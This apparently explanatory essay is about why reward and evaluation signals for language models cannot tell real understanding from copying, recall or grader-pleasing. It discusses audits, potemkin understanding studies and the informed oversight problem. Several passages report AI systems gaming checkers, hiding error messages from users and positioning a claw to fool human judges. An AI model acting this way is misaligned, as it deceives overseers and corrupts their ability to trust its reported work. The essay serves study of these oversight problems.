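# Reward signals that cannot distinguish understanding from imitation

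## What a reward signal can and cannot tell apart

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its outputs. A grader gives each output a number, called a reward signal, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If developers use the number to judge the system but not to change it, it is called an evaluation signal. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

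Reward signals can fail because they contain errors or because a system tampers with the machinery that computes them. Less obviously, a signal can grade outputs accurately and still fail, because a system that copied, memorised or guessed an output gets the same reward as one that did the work its designers intended.

The same thing can happen in a school test. Suppose a teacher sets twenty sums from a textbook that has the answers at the back. One pupil works them out, while another, who can't add, has memorized the answers. They hand in identical sheets and both get full marks. The teacher has marked every sum correctly but still doesn't know which pupil can add.

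Let x be the question and y the answer. A pupil's settled way of getting from x to y is a policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy more generally as a mapping from everything that has happened so far to a probability distribution over the next action. For a language model, the next action is the next fragment of text. The teacher is the overseer, though a program or another model can also fill that role. The mark is B(x, y), and the intended value, U(x, y), represents what the teacher wants from the pupil.

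The two functions look misleadingly alike on paper. The mark depends only on the question and the answer, while the intended value may also depend on how the answer was produced, which the notation leaves out. Whether it does depends on what the answer is for. Someone who needs the sum of 17 and 26 once, to pay a bill, gets full value from 43 however the pupil arrived at it. For someone hiring a bookkeeper, the method matters. Similarly, a research idea loses its value as new work if its author copied it from someone else.

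### People and programs as graders

Where no program can judge an output, developers ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick which of two outputs they prefer. Developers fit a reward model, a second network that predicts these choices, and train the policy on the reward model's scores. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual assumption that a person prefers the first output with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂))), where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two outputs and β measures how reliably people choose the better one. With β at 1, people choose an output with a one-point advantage 73% of the time, and they choose equally between outputs with the same reward. If people see only part of what a system did, G becomes the reward they believe it earned. The paper proves that RLHF then favours the policy whose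 work looks best to the people judging it.

When a program can judge answers, developers don't need people or a reward model to do it. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, trace the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and its popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The program compares a final answer with an answer key, or runs submitted code against a suite of tests, and returns 1 or 0. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, recommends such rewards wherever a task allows them, because they cost almost nothing, give the same score every time, and can't be raised by flattery. It adds that they are hard to game, provided the program checks the goal itself.

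DeepSeek-R1's training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the policy answer the same question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result sets how hard training pushes towards or away from that answer. If the checker accepts two of eight answers, giving them a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer gets +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. An accepted answer gets +1.73 whether the policy worked it out or recalled it from its training data.

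### The equal-reward result

That equality holds for every kind of grader. Let the reading, r, be everything the overseer has available when it sets the reward, and let f(r) be the reward it gives, between 0 and 1. The policy and the questions it receives together determine the probability P(r) of each reading. The policy's expected reward is the sum of P(r) × f(r) over all readings.

The policy affects this sum only through P(r), so two policies that give every reading the same probability have the same expected reward, whatever f is. This holds whether the marker is strict or lenient, a panel of experts or a proof checker. It also holds when marking is random, as long as the randomness is independent of how the policy produced the output. In that case, f(r) is the average mark for that reading.

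Policies seldom match exactly, so a useful version of the result has to allow for some difference between them. The standard measure is total variation distance, d, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each reading. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no reading in common. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two expected rewards differ by at most d, a well-known fact that Bshouty (2020) states as a lemma in *Lecture Note on LCSSX's Lower Bounds for Non-Adaptive Distribution-free Property Testing*.

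The gap in expected reward is the sum of f(r) × (P₁(r) − P₂(r)) over all readings r. Readings that are more likely under policy 2 contribute zero or less. Readings that are more likely under policy 1 contribute at most P₁(r) − P₂(r) each, because f never exceeds 1. These differences add up to d, so the gap is at most d.

Better analysis of the same reading can bring an overseer up to this limit but not past it. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012) gives the data processing inequality, under which no function of the reading, even a randomised one, can increase the distance between two distributions. A bigger grading model and a longer list of criteria are both functions of the reading. A library to compare the answer against could raise the limit, because it adds to the reading.

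Audits can show an overseer where answers came from, but their benefit is limited by the share of answers audited. Suppose an overseer scores answers for quality from 0 to 1 and traces the sources of 2% of them. It learns nothing about the sources of the other 98%, so if two policies' answers look equally good, the audits can raise the average score for honest work above the score for imitation by at most 0.02.

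Now suppose copied work looks slightly better. Honest answers average 0.70 for quality and copied ones average 0.75. The overseer audits 2% of answers, every audit catches a copy, and a caught copy scores zero. Copying then earns 0.98 × 0.75 = 0.735, more than honest work. To reverse that, the overseer would have to audit more than about 6.7% of answers, or score each caught copy below −1.75. The penalty works because rewards are no longer confined to the range from 0 to 1. If rewards span a range of width M, the limit on the gap becomes M × d, so rare audits can still deter copying if the penalty is large enough.

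*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a closely related result about verifiable rewards. Expected reward is the total probability that an answer is accepted, regardless of how that probability splits between correct answers and wrong ones that pass the checker. Even if a developer keeps every prompt, answer, reward and gradient from a training run, that record has the same probability distribution whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. An alarm based on the record would therefore go off equally often in both cases. This is a worst case over every pattern of right and wrong answers that fits the checker's verdicts. A developer can do better only with information that the reward did not supply, such as an independent idea of which answers are plausible.

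Their experiment with a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, shows how far a checker's acceptance rate can exceed the rate of correct answers. The model had to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers also used true labels for a quarter of the accepted answers to correct the training, correctness reached 95.2%. However, they audited far more than 2% of the answers. Correct answers in their task also earned as much checker reward as wrong ones, so the audits didn't have to overcome a reward advantage for wrong answers.

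### Missing information, costly information and untested cases

We can use the bound to work out how far a signal can separate two policies, but not why a particular signal falls short, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Sometimes a reward signal cannot tell understanding from imitation because what it reads lacks the necessary information. A pupil's written sums, for example, don't show whether the pupil added or recited the answers from memory. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured a pure case of this. Its task is to explain an access rule's decisions by saying whether the rule allows or blocks a request and naming the features of the request, such as the user's role, that determined the decision. Each rule covers 124,416 possible situations, few enough for the researchers to compute the true reasons in every one. On prepared pairs of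 explanations, they then measured how often a checker that reads only the decision would prefer the worse explanation, counting a tie as half an error. The rate was 0.504, no better than chance.

When people can't see everything a system does, training can also teach it to hide things. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can send error messages where the user never sees them. An empty log could then mean that an installation failed and the assistant hid the error, or that the assistant left the system alone. If people interpret empty logs optimistically, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an older case in which human judges evaluated a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball. The claw learned to sit between the ball and the camera, where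 it appeared to be holding the ball.

In other cases the information is in the reading but takes too much work to extract. The teacher might have thirty pages of scrap paper for each pupil and one minute to look at them. The pages may separate the pupils almost perfectly, which puts d close to 1, while a minute's skim hardly separates them. The bound still applies, but to what the teacher takes in during that minute. Lang and colleagues expect this to become normal, because checking everything an assistant does takes longer as its tasks grow. Leike and colleagues, by contrast, base their research programme on the hope that for many tasks people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. They make an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer can take as much work as finding it.

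Using a larger model to check answers sometimes helps. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison by Plesner and colleagues in which training stalled at a best reward of 0.704 with a checking model of 4 billion parameters, compared with 0.871 with one of 30 billion. But Gupta and Joshi also note that single symbols and stock opening phrases can make even large judging models accept wrong answers.

Or the two policies may differ only on cases the overseer never tries. Any new sum would expose the pupil who memorised twenty answers, but the number of questions needed depends on how rare the revealing ones are. If a share s of the questions an overseer might ask would reveal the difference, then n random questions include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. When s is 1%, the chance is 18% with twenty questions and 63% with a hundred.

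This problem is common in software testing. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding the tests 80-fold for HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, lowered measured pass rates by as much as 19.3 to 28.9%. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out that tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. A model that says a buggy program is correct is therefore rewarded whenever the tests miss the bug.

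Agents that behave alike in training can differ in their aims as well as their skill, and the difference may appear only in cases that training didn't cover. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which took one key. There were more boxes than keys during training, so an agent that aimed to collect keys would have behaved much the same as one that aimed to open boxes. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. This result is usually discussed under inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues its training objective.

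More than one of these reasons can apply to the same case. In the school test, the teacher sees no working and sets no new sum. Seeing the working or setting a new sum would have shown whether the pupil understood. With a copied essay, a new question may not show whether the writer understands, since the writer can copy again.

### What decides when rewards tie

If honest work and imitation receive the same reward, something other than the reward determines which one training produces, so one policy may be more likely than the other.

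When a reward signal accepts both understanding and recall, the mix a model ends up with may simply depend on how often it did each at the start. Suppose a model works a problem out on 1% of its attempts, recalls a stored answer on 9%, and fails on the remaining 90%. If training scales up the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, the ratio stays at 1 to 9 while the failures disappear. The trained model then works the problem out on 10% of its attempts and recalls the answer on 90%, and it receives full reward on all of them.

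Real networks do not hold that ratio fixed, because their outputs share parameters and raising the probability of one changes the probabilities of others. Moya and colleagues simulated this effect with simple policies, using the same checker and reward in all three runs. When 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at first, correctness improved along with reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

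Ease of discovery matters for the same reason. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that whether a policy can exploit a checker's error matters more than how often the error occurs. They cite arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who built a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Correct answers and wrong answers containing the word received the same reward, but using the word was much easier to learn. Correctness fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When the checker rewarded the word only half the time, the policy did not exploit the flaw. In that version, correct answers received more reward on average than wrong ones containing the word.

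Two reward signals can have the same expected value when training begins and still lead to opposite policies. *Honesty Is a Race* shows this for a model that looks for bugs. One signal rewards a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, only when a checker confirms it. The other is what the paper calls a lottery. This is consistent with the equal-reward result, which compares two fixed policies under one reward. During training, the model changes and so do the readings it produces, so expected rewards that were equal at the start can become unequal.

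Rewards that carry no information show the learner's own contribution most clearly, because every answer has the same expected reward. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines an earlier finding that benchmark scores for Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models, rose substantially after training on rewards that were random, based only on format, or incorrect. The paper's hypothesis is that training activated recall of answers the models had already stored. During training, the benchmark's answers became more predictable to a model that had seen the benchmark before, while the questions became less predictable. This pattern fits recall better than a general gain in reasoning, but the evidence is indirect.

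*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the effect of the starting model more clearly. It trained two checkpoints, or saved versions, of the OLMo-2 language model on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and the results differed. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the checkpoints themselves.

Xu (2025) observes in *The Policy Cliff* that when a reward counts only the final answer, every line of reasoning that reaches it has the same value. A model may then settle on an easy one, such as retrieving or guessing the answer and writing a plausible justification afterwards. Xu proves that where two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either of them strictly better. A slight penalty on length might therefore favour reciting, which takes fewer words than deriving. Designers might instead favour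 deriving by adding a slight bonus for something that honest work happens to produce. The sudden switch assumes a learner that always finds the exact optimum. Xu also shows that entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping some randomness in the policy, smooths the jump, so the change may be gradual in a practical training run.

Learning can stop altogether when rewards tie. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model on their decision-only reward, it soon gave the right decision on every attempt. All the rewards in a group were then equal, which left no differences to learn from, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. The faithfulness of its explanations, scored out of 1, went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error. The same starting model, trained for the same number of steps on a reward that also scored the reasons it cited, reached an average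 of 0.871.

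## What separates understanding from imitation

The pupil who can add and the pupil who memorised twenty answers differ in a way their answer sheets don't show. On a behavioural account, understanding addition means being able to answer new sums. On a rival account, it depends on the process that produces the answers. The first pupil follows a procedure that makes the answers right, while the second recalls them, and on this account the difference would matter even if both pupils gave the same answer to every possible sum.

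The accounts lead to the same conclusion about schoolchildren, because no child can memorise every sum, but to different conclusions about a system whose imitation never fails, however many questions it is asked. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block described such systems in 1980 and 1981, respectively.

### A machine with every answer stored

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. One weakness of the test is that judges are easy to fool. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a program of about two hundred lines that picked out words such as "father" and replied with a psychiatrist's stock questions. The programmer's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

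Block therefore drops the judge and considers a stricter standard, under which a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. He then describes a machine that meets this standard but, he argues, has no intelligence.

Block describes a machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation by looking up every reply. The number of possible conversations of that length is huge but finite. Suppose programmers list all those in which the second speaker's remarks make sense, perhaps by working out what one particular person would say at each point. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types out the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour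 is up. Every reply is sensible because a programmer thought of it beforehand. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

If the list reproduces Aunt Bertha's conversation exactly, a grader who reads only transcripts will give the list the same reward as Aunt Bertha. Asking more questions wouldn't help, because the list already covers every question that fits into the hour.

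Block argues that our ordinary idea of intelligence already takes into account how a performance is produced. Critics could object that he has given "intelligent" a new meaning, since people normally judge intelligence by what someone can do. In reply, he imagines a chess player, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Jones's games look brilliant, but nobody who knows the method would take them as evidence of his ability.

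Block doesn't think his argument counts against every machine, even though people design them all. When his list machine makes a good pun, it is repeating one that a programmer wrote. But a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could come up with replies that none of its designers had considered, and the intelligence in those replies would be its own.

Another objection is that the machine would be too large to build. Block roughly estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation uses about a hundred of them, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be logically possible. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested amending the claim so that a system is intelligent if it responds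 sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answers that this is a condition on what happens inside the system, so anyone who adopts it has accepted his conclusion.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, rejects an earlier step in the argument. It holds that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, Block's example does not refute the behavioural account.

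The size of the list matters more when training a real system than it does for Block. A system that replies well across 10^1500 possible conversations can't be storing them all, so its success is good evidence that it works out replies from something much shorter than a list. A benchmark of five hundred questions can't provide that evidence, because a system could easily store all the answers. Many real cases fall between these two. Block suggests that a shorter list combined with some conversational tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation.

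### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues more broadly that running a program is never enough for understanding. He was responding to programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a customer is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger.

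Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols by shape alone. When symbols come in, he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass out. He doesn't know that the people outside treat the incoming symbols as stories and questions and the outgoing ones as answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

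The best-known response, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system, including the rules and paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. Everything in the system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can say that the man's head now holds a second system, which does understand it. Searle replies that this second system "knows" only which squiggle follows which, whereas the man's English is connected to his knowledge about restaurants and hamburgers.

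Each side now relies on a judgement the other doesn't share. Block, who uses a similar example himself, warns that such judgements are easy to manipulate. He cites William Lycan's point that an observer shrunk to the size of a molecule and placed inside a brain might find it absurd that the molecules bouncing around him had anything to do with experience.

Other critics change the program's surroundings or its design. Some put the computer in control of a robot with a camera and arms, but Searle says the camera would only send more symbols into the room. Others have the program simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the cells with water pipes, has the man open and close the valves, and finds no understanding in the man or the pipes. To the objection that we know other people's minds only through their behaviour, he answers that he is asking what we attribute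 to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, but he thinks brains produce understanding through physical powers that a program alone doesn't have.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle's target is functionalism, the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is. His conclusion applies to every program, so it can't help us choose between two programs. In his view, a program that adds and one that looks up stored sums both lack understanding, although only the first would get a new sum right. Block, however, holds that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent, and he faults his own machine for its extremely simple processing. A developer could hope to train for the difference Block describes, but according to Searle,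 no change of program could produce understanding.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, explain why someone who cares only about results should still care about process. They describe a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case. Even if the model scores 95% on a benchmark of diagnoses, it may have relied on superficial cues, and the score doesn't show whether this case is one it would get wrong. She could look at its record on similar cases, but which cases count as similar depends on the disease, which she doesn't yet know. Queloz and Beckmann argue that only something inside the model that persists from case to case could justify trusting it on a new one.

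The two accounts can be combined for practical purposes. In the sense that matters for training, a system understands when it has the rule or the reasons that make its answers right, so that they stay right on untested cases. Its behaviour on new cases is the evidence of understanding, and the process that produces its answers explains that behaviour.

### Four kinds of imitation

Whether a better test could expose an imitator depends on what the imitator does in place of the work.

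Some imitators copy a source. Jones copies his chess moves, and removing one grandmaster would expose him because he would have no moves to copy. Graders often can't remove the source, so they have to look for it, and they may miss it if the copier has changed the wording. Asking a new question may not expose the copying either. Copying also doesn't prove a lack of understanding, since someone who copies an essay might have been able to write it.

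When a task asks for a rule, a system can instead list the cases it has seen. Gupta and Joshi report that trained models did this on a logic benchmark that checked only the result for each example. This is the easiest kind of imitation to expose, because the grader can apply the submitted answer to examples the system never saw, for which a rule still gives a result but a list has no entry.

A system may also recall answers it memorised in training, as Block's machine does on the largest possible scale. New questions expose this too, provided they are new, which is hard to establish for a model trained on a large part of the public internet. One way to address this is to change the numbers or facts in an old question. But a correct answer from memory doesn't show that the system lacks the rule, since most people who can multiply also know by heart that seven times eight is fifty-six.

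Finally, a system can predict what the grader will accept without knowing or copying the right answer. More questions marked by the same grader won't expose this, because the grader's habits carry over from one question to the next. Exposing it takes a check that doesn't share the grader's mistakes, such as carrying out a plan to see whether it works. This kind of imitation does harm only where the grader is wrong, because if the grader never made mistakes, a system could predict its verdicts only by getting the answers right.

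### Why an exam for people may not suit a model

Teachers ask a few questions and infer that a pupil has understood, and the inference usually holds. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains what this inference depends on.

Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation, f, is a function that labels each string 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so the set of interpretations that people might hold, Fₕ, is small. A good exam tests a keystone set, S, which is a smallest set of strings such that any interpretation in Fₕ that agrees with f\* on every string in S must be f\*.

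Their haiku example, with a few added assumptions, shows how the exam can fail. Suppose people have only three ideas of what a haiku is: three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (the correct one), three lines of 5, 8 and 5, or any three lines. If people are asked whether a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is a haiku, only those with the correct idea will say no, so this one question is a keystone set. Now suppose a model has an idea that no person has, that a haiku is any three lines with 17 syllables in total. The test poem has 18, so the model rejects it and passes. But the model would wrongly accept a poem with lines of 7, 5 and 5.

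Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. A model has it when its interpretation agrees with f\* on a whole keystone set but differs from f\* elsewhere. Each string on which it differs is a potemkin. Keystone questions are a valid test for models when Fₗ, the set of interpretations that models might hold, equals Fₕ, that is, when models misunderstand in the ways people do. The test would also be valid under the weaker condition that no wrong interpretation in Fₗ agrees with f\* on all of S.

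Without some limit on Fₗ, no short exam could work. If X contains 100 strings, there are 2^100 possible interpretations. Ten correct answers leave 2^90 of them, and only one is right. Training presumably makes most of the wrong ones very unlikely, but nobody has a list of the rest.

Queloz and Beckmann suggest a reason why models might fail in ways people don't. In people, being able to explain something usually goes with being able to use it, so one ability is evidence of the other. Queloz and Beckmann draw on research into the internal workings of language models, which finds many mechanisms running in parallel, some sound and some crude, with different combinations producing different outputs. One combination could produce a good definition and another a bad example of it. Even then, a sound mechanism may have produced the definition but had too little influence on the example.

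### How often models fail after a correct definition

To measure potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. They then asked each model to use the concept by classifying examples, generating an example under certain constraints, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit.

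The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate, which measures failure on concepts that a model had defined correctly, was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is on a different scale because guessing gives the right answer half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 correspond to chance. The models misclassified about 27% of examples, whereas they failed 40% of the generating and editing tasks. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked whether it rhymed, correctly answered that it didn't.

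The models might have had a consistent but wrong idea of each concept, or several conflicting ideas. To find out which, the researchers had nine models write examples and non-examples of the same concepts, then asked each model in a separate query to classify what it had written. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, or 0.22 on the doubled scale. On that scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.03.

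A second procedure looks for potemkins automatically, without a prepared set of concepts. It starts with a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many subjects. If the model answers correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and grades its own answers. To keep a model from doing well by approving everything, the procedure also has it write and grade slightly wrong answers. Each grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. The overall rate was 0.62, which is again doubled, so about 31% of the grades were unexpected.

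Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because the procedure misses a mistake when a model approves its own wrong answer. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and both are mistakes about the concept. In one example, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong.

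### What the failures show about understanding

Mancoridis and colleagues did not ask people to define the 32 concepts and then do the same tasks, so their study has no human baseline. They judge that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they support this with examples selected to illustrate it. Their argument needs stronger evidence, because a potemkin is by definition a failure that follows success on questions only a person who understood the concept could answer.

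A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Block had described an extreme case, a person with a photographic memory who holds a brilliant philosophical conversation from a script. If people can recite definitions without understanding them, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. The models would still have failed, but their failures wouldn't show that they misunderstand in ways no human does. The post's author suspects that people would fail less often than the models, which is plausible but untested.

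The same post objects that doubling makes the results look worse, and halves all the rates to undo it. But Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classifying rate on their main benchmark, so the 40% failure rates for generating and editing are correct as they stand.

There is some evidence that people and models make similar mistakes, at least in everyday reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and 46 open-weight models simple problems about cause and effect, then changed one word so that the correct answer changed. People and models often got the same problems wrong. People's accuracy was moderately consistent when they saw the problems again (correlation 0.60), so inattention is unlikely to explain all their errors. The study didn't use the potemkin tasks, but its result is a reason to measure the difference between Fₗ and Fₕ before assuming it is large.

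Definitions have another weakness as keystones. In the formal account, an interpretation judges whether a given definition is valid, while in the experiment the models wrote definitions themselves. Being able to write a good definition doesn't guarantee being able to spot a bad one. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on definitions that its researchers had made false, in one case by leaving out a qualifying phrase. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. Sometimes a reasoning model noticed the problem and then dismissed it. The paper concedes that people would also miss some of the subtler changes.

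In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether a stricter keystone set would solve the problem. They required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications, then counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further classifications right. The average score rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added. They call this a modest gain, but ten out of ten is a hard standard. A model with an independent 85% chance of getting each question right would meet it only 20% of the time.

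Some of the failures may have come from the marking or from extra conditions in the tasks. Models did worst at classifying psychological biases, with rates between 0.62 and 0.82. The examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority view of three hired psychologists. When models had to write an example of a bias themselves, no model's rate was above 0.27. In game theory, models did worse at generating examples than at classifying them, and two models failed every generating task. Each model had only nine of these tasks, and many came with conditions such as making every number in a table of payoffs different, so a model could understand the concept and still fail by missing a condition.

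The automatic procedure starts from a correct answer to a four-option question, which is weaker evidence of understanding than a correct definition because a model can guess right a quarter of the time. The procedure also evidently doesn't measure the same thing as the test of self-contradiction. For instance, o3-mini almost never contradicted itself about its own examples but scored 0.66 on the automatic procedure.

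All of these models are now out of date. No one seems to have repeated the study exactly on models from 2026, but *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted its method to newer ones. It used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Ordinary scoring covers only the final grid. *PotARCin* added five tasks about the same rule. Models had to write a program for it, judge whether five pairs followed it, produce a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

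On 400 public puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid 84 to 89% of the time, and two other models did so 63% and 73% of the time. The five models passed all the added tasks on only 21 to 58% of puzzles. On one puzzle, GPT-5.4 produced the right grid and then failed every added task.

Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass every task, since a model with an independent 85% chance on each of five tasks would pass all five only 44% of the time. Most of the models also ran with little time for reasoning. Some failures were lapses that didn't recur. GPT-5.4 passed everything on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 puzzles in both. An account that gives a model a single fixed interpretation, f, doesn't easily explain why it would pass a puzzle on one attempt and fail it on the next.

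Even so, the study addresses one of the main objections to the earlier one. Beger and colleagues report that models often contradicted a rule for which they had already written a correct program. Reciting a definition from memory is easy, but these programs had to give the right output on hundreds of grids. That makes it harder to dismiss the correct definition as recitation, and it fits Queloz and Beckmann's view that models can have sound mechanisms that don't always control the output. Developers have since released stronger models, so these rates may also be out of date.

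### Memorised benchmarks and altered questions

Correct answers are weak evidence of understanding if a model has already seen the questions, and models can easily memorise public benchmarks by accident. Small changes to the questions can reveal when a score depends on something other than understanding. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 older language models in which reordering the answer options in a benchmark such as MMLU could change a model's score. Reordering wouldn't affect a person who knew the answers. The result doesn't prove that the models had memorised the benchmark, since a general preference for option A would have a similar effect.

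Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math's benchmark score, so a similar rise under correct rewards isn't enough to show that a model has learned to reason better. Researchers would need to compare the two kinds of training on questions the model can't have seen.

The five models in the ARC study scored much lower on new puzzles. OpenAI's o3, the predecessor of GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 had reportedly trained on the public puzzles, so Beger and colleagues wrote 50 new ones. The models passed all five added tasks on only 1 to 8% of the new puzzles, compared with 21 to 58% of the public ones.

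Memorisation may account for some of that gap, but the new puzzles were probably also harder. Beger and colleagues place their difficulty between that of the original ARC puzzles and that of a harder second set. They kept a puzzle if at least one of the two or three colleagues who tried it found the right grid. They ran no formal study of how well people do on the five added tasks, and a score of 8% would mean something different if most people scored 90% than if they scored 20%.

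Altering the facts gives a cleaner test, because the remembered answer is then wrong. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) asked three models to write out the rules of worlds with different physics and predict what would happen in them. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of its five trials, GPT-5.5 passed two, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed one.

Recall of ordinary physics doesn't explain these failures well. GPT-5.5 got the content right in all five trials but failed three because its rules were repetitive or badly connected. None of the study's 45 predictions got the direction of an effect right but reverted to a familiar ratio. With only fifteen trials, the pass rates are very uncertain, but these models could evidently reason about facts they had never seen.

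A model's answer to a new question can also be marked wrong because the question contains an error. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-examine answers marked wrong on six physics benchmarks, and 63% of them were due to errors in the benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol answered more than 90% of the corrected questions correctly at least once in four attempts. The corrections help separate benchmark errors from model errors, but they don't show whether the model worked out its answers or remembered them.

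## The informed oversight problem

In March 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described what he called the informed oversight problem. He assumed that the overseer is more capable than the system it grades and is aligned, meaning that it tries to reward what its designers value. Such an overseer can still reward the wrong behaviour, just as a teacher who knows far more arithmetic than any pupil may not know which of two perfect answer sheets came from memory.

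### Why a more capable overseer seems to be enough

Christiano's problem has two agents: A, the system being trained, and B, its overseer. Given an input x, A produces y = A(x), and B assigns the reward B(x, A(x)). In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders restates the aim as training A to maximise the intended value, U(x, A(x)), as far as its abilities allow.

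The assumptions about B fit iterated amplification, the way Christiano hoped to train advanced systems. A person would oversee a weak system, several copies of that system would then help the person oversee a stronger one, and so on. At every step, the overseer would be more capable than the system being overseen. If a more capable overseer always gave the right rewards, people could trust each system to help oversee the next.

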